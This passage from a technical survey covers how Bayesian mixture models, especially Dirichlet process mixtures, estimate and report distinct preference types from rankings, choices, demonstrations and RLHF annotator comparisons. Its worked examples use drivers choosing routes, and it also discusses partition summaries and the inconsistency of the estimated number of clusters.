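A Plackett–Luce type is a shared set of worths, so it captures how strongly its members prefer one option to another. Suppose one group assigns worths of 10, 9 and 1 to the motorway, coast and main road, and another assigns 10, 1.1 and 1. Both groups have the same order of preference, but the first ranks the motorway top 50% of the time and the second 83%. A Plackett–Luce mixture can separate them with enough data. An ordinary Mallows type cannot represent a near-tie between two neighbouring options and a wide gap between the next two, because every adjacent swap away from its central ranking lowers the probability by the same factor.

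The Mallows model has the advantage of separating the central ordering from the amount of variation around it. If two types have the same central ordering but different values of φ, the analyst can see at once that they may be one preference with two levels of consistency. In a Plackett–Luce mixture, as in the reward mixtures, noise changes the worths, so the analyst has to compare their logarithms on a common scale to spot such a pair.

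### When each person answers only a few questions

Pairwise comparisons are easy to answer but carry less information than choices from a full set. For a coast lover with rewards (0, 0, 2) and β = 1, a trip favours the coast reward over the motorway reward by 1.36 nats on average, a full ranking of the three routes by 1.90, and a comparison of two routes chosen at random by 0.76. The five coast lovers among 100 drivers, who needed 3.1 trips each to stand out, would each need about 2.2 rankings or 5.5 random comparisons. Comparing only the motorway and the coast would reduce the 5.5 comparisons to 2.7.

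If each person gives only one answer, types may be impossible to recover however many people take part. *MoPLEx* (2026) gives an example with four responses. In one population, half the people rank them A, B, C, D and the other half B, A, D, C. In another, half rank them A, B, D, C and the other half B, A, C, D. Any question about two or three of the responses gets the same mix of answers in both populations. Asking the same person to compare A with B and C with D would tell the populations apart, because people who prefer A to B also prefer C to D in the first population but prefer D to C in the second.

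*Learning Mixtures of Plackett-Luce Models* (2016) proved that even full rankings of n options cannot identify k Plackett–Luce types when n is at most 2k − 1, according to *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry Model* (2026). For two types and a recurring set of options, *On the identifiability of mixtures of ranking models* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) proved that pairwise comparisons determine a Bradley–Terry mixture, except for a negligible set of parameter values, if there are at least five options and all pairs are compared. Five options give ten pairwise shares, enough to determine nine unknowns (four ratios of worths for each type and one weight), while four options give only six shares for seven unknowns.

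Zuccato, Vinciotti and Vitelli (2026), in *Bayesian nonparametric Mallows model for clustering preference data*, tested a Dirichlet process mixture on sparse answers. They simulated 100 people of three types, each answering about 30 of the 435 possible comparisons among 30 items. In every sweep, their sampler draws a full ranking for each person that is consistent with that person's answers. It recovered three types in 26 of 30 data sets. The usual alternative, fitting several finite mixtures and looking for the "elbow" where adding groups stops helping much, gave three types in only 10 data sets and was inconclusive in 9.

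In those 26 data sets, the model found the right number of types but still put some people in the wrong group. The adjusted Rand index averaged 0.79, and a finite mixture fixed at three types did no better. Zuccato and colleagues attribute the errors mainly to people whose answers gave little information about their preferences. The count also depended on a strong prior. They fixed α at 0.025, which gives an 88% prior chance that all 100 people share one type.

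They then applied the method to film ratings by 206 people, converted into comparisons, with α = 0.007. The posterior probability of two types was about 98%, while the elbow plot suggested two, six or eight. People in the two types had average ages of 32 and 26. But knowing about the types hardly affected predictions. The Dirichlet process mixture and a two-type finite mixture both gave the correct answer to a withheld comparison an average probability of 0.68. Each further type lowers the log prior probability by five nats more at this α than at α = 1, so the two-type result needs checking with larger values of α.

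*What Does Disagreement Mean?* (2026) points out that people may disagree in pairwise data because they have lasting differences, or because the format forces them to choose when they have no preference. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) describes an argument by Chidambaram and colleagues that binary comparisons alone may not separate groups with different preferences, and that three-way comparisons can help.

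### How language-model researchers choose the number of groups

Language model developers collect large numbers of comparisons. An annotator picks the better of two responses to a prompt, and a reward model learns to score responses so that a Bradley–Terry rule predicts these picks. As Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) explain in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, many methods treat prompts as independent, so again no planning is needed. The reward is often a weighted sum of features that the language model computes from the prompt and response.

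Most work on groups of annotators fixes the number of groups beforehand. *SharedRep-RLHF* (2025) describes one influential method, MaxMin-RLHF, which assumes a given number of subpopulations, each with its own Bradley–Terry reward.

*MiCRo* (Shen, Yao and colleagues, 2025) also fixes the number of reward functions, or heads, using ten for the RPR data set and five for HelpSteer2. The model weights the heads for each comparison based on the prompt and does not use annotators' identities. Both data sets contained ratings of responses on separate criteria, such as clarity, humour and factual accuracy in RPR. The researchers turned the ratings on each criterion into comparisons and mixed these together for training, so the heads represent criteria more than kinds of people. Picking the best head for each RPR criterion gave 92% accuracy on average, compared with 66% for a single reward.

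Shen and colleagues varied the number of heads and found that too few hurt accuracy, while extra heads did little harm, so the number of heads is a poor estimate of how many types exist. The ten RPR heads seem to form about three groups. Three heads do well on clarity, scientific rigour and factual accuracy but badly on creativity, six do the reverse, and one does well on most criteria. The training objective also pushes the heads towards equal weights, whereas a Dirichlet process favours a few large types. Shen and colleagues suggest merging heads whose predictions are highly correlated, which would bring the number closer to a count of distinct preferences.

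In *Exploring Re-inforcement Learning via Human Feedback under User Heterogeneity*, Shashidhar, Mishra and Kotecha (2026) clustered 21 annotators who had compared summaries of Reddit posts. They learned a vector for each annotator along with the reward model, then divided the annotators into two groups by the similarity of their vectors. They chose the number of groups by hand and give no criterion. A single reward model identified the preferred summary in 52.1% of held-out comparisons, and separate models for the two groups did so in 53.2% and 52.7%. All three results are close to the 50% expected from guessing, and they report no error bars or comparison with random groupings, so the gains are poor evidence for two types. The similarities also changed with the length of the vectors. Some pairs of annotators had similarities near 0.8 with vectors of length 8, but the highest similarity reported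 for the group of 21 with length 16 is 0.45.

No Dirichlet process mixture of reward models for language-model annotators seems to have appeared by December 2026. The closest recent work is the Mallows mixture by Zuccato and colleagues, but it requires people to judge the same items repeatedly, and annotators usually see new responses to every prompt. A mixture of reward models could score new responses from their features. Testing a candidate reward would take little computation, since each comparison requires only a weighted sum of feature differences.

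Two obstacles remain. First, the data would have to record who made each comparison. Shirali and colleagues prove that, without this information, no estimator in a broad class that includes maximum likelihood can consistently estimate how much preferences vary between people. Second, the rewards would have many dimensions (Liu and colleagues list 4,096 features for the common model Mistral 7B), so the chance of opening a new type would depend heavily on the width of G0. Annotators also may not fall into types at all, and *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) allows their reward weights to vary continuously.

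## Fitting types to consumer choice data

Economists and marketing researchers often assume that tastes vary continuously from person to person. Their data are like very short demonstrations in which each person chooses repeatedly among options with known prices and other features. Researchers have used the Dirichlet process to model these choices in two ways, only one of which gives types in the sense used so far.

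### Point masses and normal components

The standard model is the random-coefficient logit, or mixed logit. Person i has a vector of taste weights b_i, with one weight for each feature, and chooses option j with probability

P(i chooses j) = exp(x_j · b_i) / Σ exp(x_k · b_i)

where x_j lists the features of option j and the sum runs over all available options k. This is the softmax rule with β fixed at 1, so people who choose more consistently have larger weights. The weights come from a population distribution, which the analyst estimates from everyone's choices. Most studies assume that this distribution is normal, which makes it symmetric with a single peak.

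A Dirichlet process can replace this assumption. The point-mass model puts it directly on the weights:

b_i ~ G

G ~ DP(α, G0)

Since G is discrete, everyone of the same type has identical tastes, as in Choi and Kim's reward mixture. The smoothed model instead puts the Dirichlet process on the means and covariances of normal distributions:

b_i ~ N(μ_i, Σ_i)

(μ_i, Σ_i) ~ G

G ~ DP(α, G0)

People in the same component now share a mean and a covariance, but each person has different weights. The components add up to a smooth curve that can approximate almost any distribution of tastes. The components are not types, because one group of people may need several of them. For example, Kim, Menzefricke and Feinberg (2004), in *Assessing Heterogeneity in Discrete Choice Models Using a Dirichlet Process Prior*, use a mixture of six normal distributions to approximate a skewed distribution with a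 single peak.

### Drivers who differ only in degree

Suppose 100 drivers all prefer the motorway, but by different amounts. Their rewards are (r, 0, 0), with r spread evenly between 1 and 3, and β = 1. The least keen driver takes the motorway on 58% of trips and the keenest on 91%. The drivers do not form distinct groups, because neighbouring values of r differ by only 0.02.

With one type, the point-mass model predicts that every driver takes the motorway on 77% of trips. Splitting the drivers at r = 2 gives one type that takes it on 69% of trips and another that takes it on 86%. This raises the log likelihood by about 2 nats each time all 100 drivers make a trip. The prior penalty for the split is 70 nats at α = 1, so this grouping becomes more probable than a single type after about 35 trips each. Having more than one type becomes more probable even sooner, because many similar groupings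 also fit well. Splitting the lower half again takes about 107 trips each, and splitting the upper half takes about 186. With long enough records, every driver would have a separate type.

In the smoothed model, a single component with a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 0.58 covers all the drivers. The fit is imperfect because the true distribution is flat with sharp edges, but a perfect fit would improve the log likelihood by at most 0.18 nats per driver on average, no matter how many trips each driver made. Longer records therefore don't lead to ever more components in the smoothed model. Many more drivers still could, since the components have the wrong shape.

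### Forty-two kinds of detergent buyer

Kim and colleagues used the point-mass model and saw this kind of splitting. They first simulated households from two well-separated groups, with tastes that varied continuously within each group. Each household made 21 purchases. When tastes within the groups were normally distributed, the most probable number of types was 8 for 150 households and 14 for 400. When tastes were skewed, it was 9 and 18. The prior favoured very small values of α and an expected count of about two types, so it was not responsible for the extra types.

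They then fitted the model to scanner records of 6,682 purchases of four brands of liquid detergent, using price, advertising, in-store displays and brand as features. They report 429 households, although their final segment sizes add up to 492. The most probable number of types was 42, with a 90% interval from 35 to 48.

To identify customer segments from the 42 components, Kim and colleagues matched the components across posterior samples, assigned each household to its most probable component, and kept only the components that received at least one household. In the two simulations with 400 households, this recovered both groups without error. For the detergent data, it left three segments, with 278, 201 and 13 households. The largest was the least sensitive to price, and the smallest strongly preferred one brand.

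The three segments are less certain than the simulations suggest, because the simulated groups were far apart while the detergent segments overlapped heavily. Kim and colleagues also did not fit any other model for comparison, so their study does not show whether the point-mass model predicts purchases better than a normal distribution would.

### Smooth distributions of shoppers

Burda, Harding and Hausman (2008), in *A Bayesian Mixed Logit-Probit Model for Multinomial Choice*, used the smoothed model to study where 675 households in Houston bought groceries over 24 months. The households chose among five named stores and an "other" category. The main features were the distance to each store and that distance multiplied by the price of a basket of groceries. The researchers compared the model with a logit in which everyone has the same tastes and with a model in which tastes are normally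 distributed.

The sampler used about 18 components on average, but the estimated distribution had only three notable peaks. Most households cared little about price or distance. One smaller group would travel farther for a bargain, and another would pay more to shop nearby. The normal model could not show these groups because it has only one peak. This comparison uses the estimated distributions, not predictions of new choices.

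The number of components depended partly on a limit that Burda and colleagues placed on each component's variance. They set the limit because, with a vague prior on the covariances, one component tended to spread over the whole range of tastes. For the price-distance weight, the limit corresponds to a standard deviation of about 0.63. In a simpler model with only this weight, the distribution had peaks near 0 and −5, so covering it took many components this narrow. Changing α from 0.5 to 100 left the estimated distributions much the same, though large values added some small local peaks.

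The peaks also depended on which features the model included. When Burda and colleagues left out households' general preferences for particular stores, the distribution had many more peaks.

Rossi (2014), in *Bayesian Non- and Semi-parametric Methods and Applications*, recommends mixtures of normals for many problems in economics and marketing. The analyst can use a large fixed number of components or let the number grow as large as the sample size. Rossi wants a flexible but smooth distribution and uses priors to prevent overfitting, so the exact number of components matters little.

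### Testing predictions on new people

*Semi-Parametric Hierarchical Bayes Estimates of New Yorkers' Willingness to Pay* (Krueger, Rashidi and Vij, 2019) tested whether the extra flexibility improves predictions. For each of seven hypothetical trips, 1,507 New Yorkers chose between a private ride-hailing service, a shared one and their current way of travelling. The services differed in time, cost, whether the vehicle was electric and whether it had a driver.

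Krueger and colleagues modelled willingness to pay, which is the weight on a feature divided by the weight on money. This ratio is useful for finding types because differences in noise cancel out. They gave price sensitivity its own normal distribution and used the Dirichlet process only for willingness to pay.

They fitted three models to 1,207 people and predicted one choice by each of the other 300, repeating this for 20 random splits. The table converts their average log probabilities into typical (geometric mean) probabilities of the choices people made:

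| Distribution of tastes | Minutes to fit | Choices used for fitting | New people's choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| One normal | 7 | 0.658 | 0.400 |
| Two normal components | 27 | 0.660 | 0.402 |
| Dirichlet process mixture of normals | 127 | 0.666 | 0.402 |

The Dirichlet process mixture fitted best, even after a penalty for complexity, but it had no advantage in predicting the choices of new people. This test could not have revealed much, because predicting one choice by a new person requires averaging over the whole population, and different distributions can have nearly the same average. Predicting several choices by the same new person would have been a more demanding test.

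The models disagreed about how many people strongly dislike sharing a vehicle. Under the Dirichlet process mixture, about 30% of people would pay at least $20 per hour to avoid it, compared with about 13% under the single normal distribution. In both mixtures, roughly a third of the sample would pay substantial amounts to avoid sharing, and the other two thirds were indifferent or preferred to share. Two components were enough to find this split, so the Dirichlet process added little and took more computing time.

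Krueger and colleagues also simulated 1,000 people with known tastes. When the population contained three skewed groups and each person made eight choices, the predicted probabilities misplaced about 1.0% of choices with the single normal, 0.5% with the two-component mixture and 0.4% with the Dirichlet process mixture. In another simulation, everyone belonged to one skewed group. Both mixtures appeared to use one component for the peak and another for the tail, so an analyst who counted components would have reported two types.

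Point-mass models can also predict well. *A Dirichlet Process Mixture Model of Discrete Choice* (2018) applied one to motorists' route choices. The model fitted the data and predicted choices better than a finite mixture of point masses and several mixed logits with standard distributions. Good predictions do not show that the motorists fell into types, because enough point masses can approximate a continuous distribution.

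No study from 2024 to 2026 seems to have compared the point-mass and smoothed models on the same data. The newest related work, *Online Bayesian Inference for a Dirichlet Process Mixture of Binary Logit Models* (Watanabe, Choudhury and Hess, 2026), updates a point-mass model as each new trip record arrives. Its results came close to those from rerunning a standard sampler on all the data. But the model clusters trips rather than travellers, so its clusters would be hard to interpret as kinds of people.

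### Allowing variation within reward types

Most of the reward mixtures described earlier use point masses, so slight differences within a group can split it even if the choice model and every demonstrator's β are exactly right. A smoothed reward mixture would draw each demonstrator's own reward function from a normal distribution around the group's centre.

In this model, the sampler would have to plan whenever it proposes a new reward for a demonstrator, but not when it updates group labels, even if it opens a new group. Updating labels only requires comparing the demonstrators' current rewards with the normal distributions. With 100 demonstrators and one proposal for each, a sweep would take about 100 planning solves, roughly as many as Algorithm 8 with one candidate. Imai and colleagues' method of reusing past solutions would suit this model well.

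The analyst would still have to choose how much variation to allow within a group. A reasonable approach is to decide in advance which differences in behaviour are too small to matter, choose the prior on the covariances accordingly, and check how the results change with wider and narrower groups.

### Which questions need types

Many practical questions do not require the right number of types. De Blasi, James and Lau (2010) prove that, under mild conditions on the prior, a Bayesian mixed logit learns the correct choice probabilities as data accumulate. The result does not cover the number of components.

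A wrong grouping can still give good forecasts, as the example of the 100 motorway drivers shows. If a toll lowers everyone's motorway reward by 0.5, the true share of motorway trips falls from 77.2% to 67.9%, and the model with two false types predicts 67.7%. Two types are therefore enough to estimate an elasticity, the percentage change in demand when a price rises by 1%.

Questions about the extremes depend on the shape of the distribution, and dividing the drivers into a few types can make the answers worse. Suppose the toll is worth 1.25, and the town wants to know how many drivers would now prefer another road. The true answer is 12.5%. The model with two types gives zero, because both of its motorway rewards, 1.48 and 2.47, exceed the toll. The single normal component gives about 10%.

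Targeting doesn't always need types either. A company that can make a different offer to each customer needs an estimate of that customer's tastes, which the smoothed model provides. A company that can offer only three plans needs three groups of customers, but its own constraints set that number. Kim and colleagues likewise suggest that the useful number of segments depends on how finely a firm can divide its market.

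Discrete types matter when the question is whether people have distinct aims, such as whether some demonstrators want to avoid an obstacle that others want to hit. An analyst who finds several types with a point-mass model should also fit a smoothed model and check whether the groups remain separate. If the estimated rewards form a continuous range, the analyst would do better to report that range than a number of types.

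## Reporting types from posterior samples

A sampling run produces thousands of draws, each of which divides the demonstrators into types and gives every type a reward function. Few of these divisions occur more than once. In *Bayesian cluster analysis*, Wade and Ghahramani (2015) drew 10,000 groupings of 82 galaxies by speed and got 9,636 different ones. The analyst has to condense the draws into a readable summary, but averaging each type's reward over the draws does not work.

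### Label switching

The labels have no meaning in the model, so type 1 in one draw may be type 2 in the next. Suppose that two draws for Anna, who prefers the motorway, and Ben, who prefers the coast road, look like this:

| | Type 1 | Type 2 |
|---|---|---|
| First draw | Anna, (2.1, 0, 0) | Ben, (0, 0, 1.9) |
| Second draw | Ben, (0, 0, 2.1) | Anna, (1.9, 0, 0) |
| Average by label | (1.05, 0, 1.05) | (0.95, 0, 0.95) |

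The draws agree almost perfectly about the two drivers, yet the average for each label is a driver who is indifferent between the motorway and the coast. This happens because of label switching. Five types can be labelled in 120 equivalent ways, and a sampler that runs long enough will move between them.

Sorting the types in each draw by their motorway reward would work in this example. It fails once some drivers prefer the main road, because main-road lovers and coast lovers both have a motorway reward near zero, so chance decides which type comes first. Sorting by either of the other roads fails in the same way. *CliPS* (Malsiner-Walli, Frühwirth-Schnatter and Grün, 2026) gives an example with four clusters, each with six means. No single mean differs across all four clusters, and only one of the 15 pairs of means separates them all. With 16 reward weights, as in Choi and Kim's grid problem,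 an analyst would rarely know which weight to sort by.

### The co-clustering matrix

The co-clustering matrix records, for every pair of people, the share of draws in which they have the same type. This share does not depend on how the types are labeled. Suppose Cleo drives much like Anna, and Dan's few trips are hard to classify. In ten draws, Anna and Cleo always share a type and Ben never joins them. Dan joins Anna and Cleo in four draws, joins Ben in three, and has a separate type in three.

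| | Anna | Ben | Cleo | Dan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.4 |
| Ben | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.3 |
| Cleo | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.4 |
| Dan | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 1 |

### Choosing one partition

To get a single partition from the posterior draws, the analyst chooses a loss function, which measures how wrong one partition would be if another were true. The best estimate is the partition with the lowest average loss over the draws.

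Binder's loss counts the pairs of people that one partition puts together and the other separates. The partition in which Dan joins Anna and Cleo differs from the one in which Dan joins Ben on three of the six pairs (Dan and Anna, Dan and Cleo, Dan and Ben), so the loss is 3.

The variation of information, or VI, measures how uncertain we would still be about a random person's type in one partition after learning their type in the other, and adds the same quantity in the opposite direction. Balocchi and Wade (2025), in *Beyond point estimation*, write it as a sum over people, which simplifies to

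VI = (1/n) × Σ log₂(a_i b_i / c_i²)

where a_i and b_i are the sizes of person i's type in the two partitions, and c_i is the number of people, including i, who share i's type in both. For the same two partitions, Anna and Cleo contribute 0.58 bits each, Ben 1 and Dan 2.58. Dividing the total by four gives a VI of 1.19 bits, out of a possible 2 for four people.

The table gives the average loss of each grouping over the ten draws:

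| Grouping | Share of draws | Average Binder's loss | Average VI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dan with Anna and Cleo | 40% | 1.5 | 0.56 |
| Dan with Ben | 30% | 1.5 | 0.63 |
| Dan alone | 30% | 1.1 | 0.43 |

Under both losses, the best partition gives Dan his own type. This partition has three types, although 70% of the draws have two. Dan's separate type is a compromise between two plausible assignments, and a reader could easily mistake it for evidence of a third kind of driver.

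### How the loss affects the number of small types

In larger problems, the two losses can rank estimates very differently. Suppose 100 people truly form five types of 20. Putting everyone in one type gets 4,000 pairs wrong, while giving everyone a separate type gets only 950 wrong, so Binder's loss is lower for 100 types. VI is lower for the single type, at 2.32 bits against 4.32. Wade and Ghahramani find the behaviour of Binder's loss counter-intuitive and recommend VI.

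They tested both losses on data from four overlapping normal distributions:

| Data points | Clusters, Binder | Clusters, VI | Misplaced points, Binder | Misplaced points, VI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 9 | 4 | 13 | 9 |
| 400 | 17 | 4 | 31 | 18 |
| 800 | 24 | 4 | 62 | 47 |
| 1,600 | 41 | 4 | 93 | 49 |

The extra clusters under Binder's loss held points on the borders between the real clusters. Under this loss, a person should join a type rather than stay alone only if their average probability of sharing a type with its members exceeds 50%. Under VI, a person with a slightly lower average can still belong if some of the members are usually assigned to the same type as them, even as that type changes across posterior samples.

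VI can also merge real types. Balocchi and Wade generated 600 points from two heavily overlapping normal distributions. The VI estimate had one cluster and the Binder estimate had 59, while the median number of clusters in the draws was seven. Reporting only one of these figures would hide how much they differ.

*Package {salso}* (Dahl, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) lets the user set different penalties for the two kinds of mistake, a for separating people who belong together and 2 − a for grouping people who don't. For Binder's loss, *Loss-based Objective and Penalizing Priors for Model Selection Problems* (2023) gives the best partition as the one that maximises the sum of p_ij − (2 − a)/2 over all pairs it puts together, where p_ij is the pair's entry in the co-clustering matrix. Raising a from 1 to 1.3 lowers the threshold, (2 − a)/2, from 0.5 to 0.35, so Dan joins Anna and Cleo. *Entropy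 regularization in probabilistic clustering* (2023) instead adds an entropy penalty to discourage many small, noisy clusters. The salso package can also search for a value of a that produces a requested number of types. That may be useful for presentation, but the analyst has then chosen the number of types rather than inferred it from the data.

### Searching for the best partition

Four people have only 15 possible partitions, so we can check them all. For larger groups, many analysts use SALSO, a randomised search that works as follows:

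1. Start from a random grouping, or add people one at a time wherever the average loss is lowest.
2. Take the people in random order and move each to the existing or new type that gives the lowest average loss. Repeat until no single move helps.
3. Break up a whole type and reassign its members one by one. Undo the change if the loss has not fallen.
4. Repeat the search from several starting points, 16 by default, and keep the best result.

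The search uses only the stored partitions, so it needs no planning. It can find partitions the sampler never visited. Wade and Ghahramani used a similar greedy search and found that the best partition was absent from the draws in almost all their examples.

### How far the partition could be wrong

Wade and Ghahramani describe uncertainty with a credible ball, the smallest set of partitions around the estimate that contains at least 95% of the posterior probability. The analyst measures the distance from the estimate to every draw and takes the smallest radius that covers at least 95% of them. For the four drivers, the radius is 0.69 bits and the ball contains all three groupings. For the galaxies, the VI estimate had three clusters, but the ball included partitions with from 2 to 15 clusters. Wade and Ghahramani also found that a heat map of the co-clustering matrix made the groupings look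 more certain than the ball did.

Page, Barrientos and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification in Bayesian Clustering*, object that partitions in the ball may have little in common beyond their distance from the centre. Their method, CHIPS, looks for the largest set of people whose grouping among themselves is the same in at least a chosen share of the draws. With that share set at 95%, it would keep Anna, Ben and Cleo, whose grouping never changes, and leave Dan out. The analyst can then report the probabilities for Dan's group separately: 40% with Anna and Cleo, 30% with Ben and 30% alone. This seems easier to explain than a radius in bits.

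Sometimes the draws support two different groupings. Balocchi and Wade's method, WASABI, summarises the posterior with a few partitions and a weight for each. It assigns every draw to the nearest representative partition, replaces each representative with the best partition for its draws, and repeats until the result settles. For the 600 overlapping points, it put about 50% of the weight on there being one cluster and the rest on there being two, which is more informative than an estimate of 1, 7 or 59 clusters. *Conformalized Bayesian Inference, with Applications to Random Partition Models* (2025) and *Model-free Bayesian Clustering and Multimodal Posterior Summarisation* (2026) present methods that also produce several representative groupings, and the second method can leave some people ungrouped.

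As Page and colleagues point out, none of these summaries can correct a sampler that has not converged.

### Recovering the reward functions

An analyst who has a partition can attach rewards to it in several ways. *Bayesian local clustering of functional data via semi-Markovian random partitions* (2025) uses a simple average. Applied to rewards, this method averages the members' rewards over all draws, whatever their labels. This works for Anna and Cleo. But suppose that Dan's reward is (2, 0, 0) when he joins them, (0, 0, 2) when he joins Ben and (1, 0, 1) when he is alone. The average for Dan's type is (1.1, 0, 0.9), which again blends two preferences.

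Another option is to fix the partition and run only the reward updates. With five types, this takes about five planning solves per sweep, and Dan's reward depends only on Dan's trips and the prior. However, this treats the partition as certain, so the reward intervals will be too narrow. Page and colleagues avoid this by keeping every draw that contains the confident part of the grouping. In the example, all ten draws contain it, so the estimate of the motorway reward includes the uncertainty about whether Dan belongs to that type.

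CliPS starts from the reward functions instead of the partition:

1. Find the most common number of occupied types and keep only the draws with that number. (The next section considers how far to trust it.)
2. Pool all the reward functions from these draws, ignore their labels, and sort them into that number of groups with k-means, a standard clustering method.
3. Check that the types in each draw went to different groups, and discard any draw in which two types went to the same one.
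4. Relabel the remaining draws by group and summarise each group's rewards.

In the two draws for Anna and Ben, the groups would be {(2.1, 0, 0), (1.9, 0, 0)} and {(0, 0, 1.9), (0, 0, 2.1)}, with averages of (2, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 2).

The non-permutation rate is the share of draws discarded in step 3. A high rate means that the supposed types overlap too much to be described separately, but a low rate does not confirm the number of types. Malsiner-Walli and colleagues fitted a Dirichlet process mixture to the behaviour of 93 children and found two clearly distinct groups, with a rate of zero. Yet only 978 of the 2,000 draws had two groups, and the rest had more.

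Malsiner-Walli and colleagues fitted a finite mixture to the wage histories of 1,000 Austrian workers. The most common number of groups was nine, with a rate of 8%, but in nearly half of the nine-group draws, one group contained a single worker. They wanted a few large groups, so they reported eight, which had a rate of 1.4%.

### Comparing rewards that produce the same behaviour

Clustering raw rewards can produce badly wrong types. The rewards (2, 0, 0) and (5, 3, 3) imply identical choices but are 5.2 units apart, while the motorway reward (2, 0, 0) and the coast reward (0, 0, 2) are only 2.8 apart. The first pair differs by a constant added to every road's reward, and such shifts will occur in practice if the prior is wide. When G0 gives each road an independent normal reward with a standard deviation of 10, the average of the three rewards has a standard deviation of 5.8 across draws,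 however many trips the drivers make.

CliPS lets the analyst cluster a summary of each type's parameters instead of the parameters themselves. For rewards, the summary could be the normalised reward or the policy. The choice matters when people differ in consistency, since consistent and inconsistent motorway lovers share a normalised reward but have different policies. Normalised rewards are better for counting preferences, and policies for describing behaviour.

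When comparing policies, the analyst should give most weight to the states that demonstrators visited, because the prior largely determines the inferred behaviour elsewhere. Two types with similar policies may still behave differently in a new environment, so the analyst should also keep the reward draws.

### What to include in a report

A report should include the chosen partition, the loss function and penalties used to choose it, and whether another loss gives a different partition. It should also include a measure of uncertainty, such as the set of people whose grouping is stable or a few weighted alternative partitions.

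Type sizes need a definition that does not depend on labels. One solution is to report the size of the type that contains a particular person. For example, Anna's type has three members in 40% of the draws and two in the rest. The analyst should also check small types under a different prior. Celeux and colleagues fitted a fourth component to enzyme measurements under two priors on the component weights. Under one prior, a component with 61% of the weight split into parts of 38% and 23%, while under the other, a new component appeared with a weight of 1.2%. The fitted distributions were very similar, so the data gave little basis for choosing between the two results.

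For each type's reward, choice probabilities in a few familiar situations, with intervals, will mean more to most readers than a list of weights.

Finally, the report should name the people who fit no type well and explain why. Someone who is alone in nearly every draw may have an unusual preference. Someone like Dan, who moves between types, has probably supplied too little data. Others are harder to spot because the model assigns them with high probability to a type that describes them badly. Suppose a driver takes the motorway and the coast road five times each. A motorway lover with β = 1 would take the coast road that often in about 0.2% of ten-trip records, but if the motorway type is large, the prior may still keep the driver in it. Simulating records from each type and comparing them with the real records of its members would reveal such cases.

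## Interpreting the number of types as data accumulate

The number of types an analyst reports depends partly on how much data they had, and data can grow in two ways. The analyst can recruit more drivers, with ten trips each, which increases n, the number of units being clustered. If α is fixed, the new drivers tend to add small types even when all drivers have the same reward function. The analyst can also follow the same drivers for longer, which leaves n unchanged. Longer records make each driver's type more certain, but they also reveal ever smaller differences between drivers.

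If the model gives every trip its own type label, however, longer histories also increase n. Following 100 drivers for 100 trips each instead of ten raises n from 1,000 to 10,000. At α = 1, the expected number of types under the prior then rises from 7.5 to 9.8, even though the drivers are the same.

### Why more demonstrators bring extra types

Miller and Harrison (2013), in *A simple example of Dirichlet process mixture inconsistency*, fitted a Dirichlet process mixture of normal distributions with variance 1 to data from a single normal distribution with variance 1. They used a standard normal prior for the means and α = 1. The correct number of clusters is one, but the posterior probability of one cluster goes to zero as the sample grows.

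Their proof compares one cluster with two. Giving one particular observation its own cluster has prior odds of only 1/(n − 1) relative to a single cluster. But any of the n observations could be the one split off, so together these splits have prior odds of about 1, however large n is. In the limit, their combined posterior odds are still at least 0.35, which keeps the probability of one cluster below about 74%. Splitting off groups of two, three, four or more observations adds terms proportional to 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on. The sum of these terms grows without bound, so the probability of one cluster falls to zero.

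The same reasoning works for drivers. Suppose all n drivers share the motorway reward r = (2, 0, 0) and each makes ten trips. When n is large, the posterior odds of giving driver i a separate type, compared with one type for everybody, are about

α/(n − 1) × m(D_i)/P(D_i | r)

where m(D_i) is the probability of the driver's record averaged over rewards drawn from G0. For the driver in the sampling example, who made seven trips by motorway, two by main road and one by coast, the ratio m/P is 0.21. Most drivers have a ratio below 1, but a few with unusual records have much higher ones. The expected ratio is exactly 1, because weighting m(D)/P(D | r) by P(D | r) and adding over all possible records gives the sum of m(D). The total odds for all n drivers therefore tend to α. Pairs contribute α/2, groups of three α/3, and so on. At α = 1, groups of up to ten people already make two types 2.9 times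 as probable as one.

Miller and Harrison argue that the posterior can keep tiny extra types as data accumulate mainly because the prior favors unequal type sizes and so penalizes such types too weakly, rather than because the expected number of types under the prior grows.

The limiting behavior may appear only with a very large number of drivers. In a realistic sample, an extra type is plausible only if its reward is so close to the true one that the two can't be distinguished from one driver's record. With a standard normal G0 and 1,000 drivers, the total odds of a spurious type containing one driver are roughly 0.4α with ten trips per driver and 0.1α with 100.

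### How general the problem is

Miller and Harrison proved in a general theorem that the posterior probability of the true number of components does not converge to 1 in Dirichlet and Pitman–Yor process mixtures with fixed parameters. The theorem covers normal, exponential, gamma and log-normal components, and Weibull components with a fixed shape, each with a suitable conjugate prior. It also covers almost any discrete family, including the Poisson, binomial and multinomial.

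The discrete case includes reward mixtures. If every driver makes ten trips, only finitely many records are possible, and under the softmax rule each has positive probability for every reward, so the theorem's conditions hold. The theorem is weaker than the result for one normal component because it rules out certainty about the true number but doesn't show which other numbers receive the remaining probability.

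Alamichel and colleagues extended the theorem to a wider class of nonparametric priors and to some of their finite approximations, including the mixture with K possible types and Dirichlet parameters α/K. Choosing a large finite K therefore doesn't avoid the problem, because the theorem still applies whenever the true number of types is smaller than K.

Yang, Xia and colleagues (2019), in *On Posterior Inference for the Number of Clusters*, measured how strongly the posterior favours one more cluster. For one-dimensional normal components with variance 1, they found lower limits on the ratio

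P(K_n = s + 1 | data) / P(K_n = s | data)

If the prior for the means is uniform on an interval of length L that contains the data, the ratio is at least Cα/(sL) for large enough samples, where C is an unspecified constant. If that prior is normal with standard deviation τ, the lower bound is Cα/(s²(1 + τ)). Neither bound requires the data to come from a finite mixture. A Pitman–Yor discount σ raises the two bounds by amounts proportional to σ/L and σ/(s(1 + τ)).

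A wider prior for the means lowers both limits, just as a wide G0 discourages new reward types, but does not remove the problem. Yang and colleagues also show that, under the uniform prior, the ratio grows without limit for every fixed s, so the posterior probability of any given number of clusters tends to zero. They do not know how quickly this happens, and note that it may be very slow when the data vary little.

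### A few large types and many tiny ones

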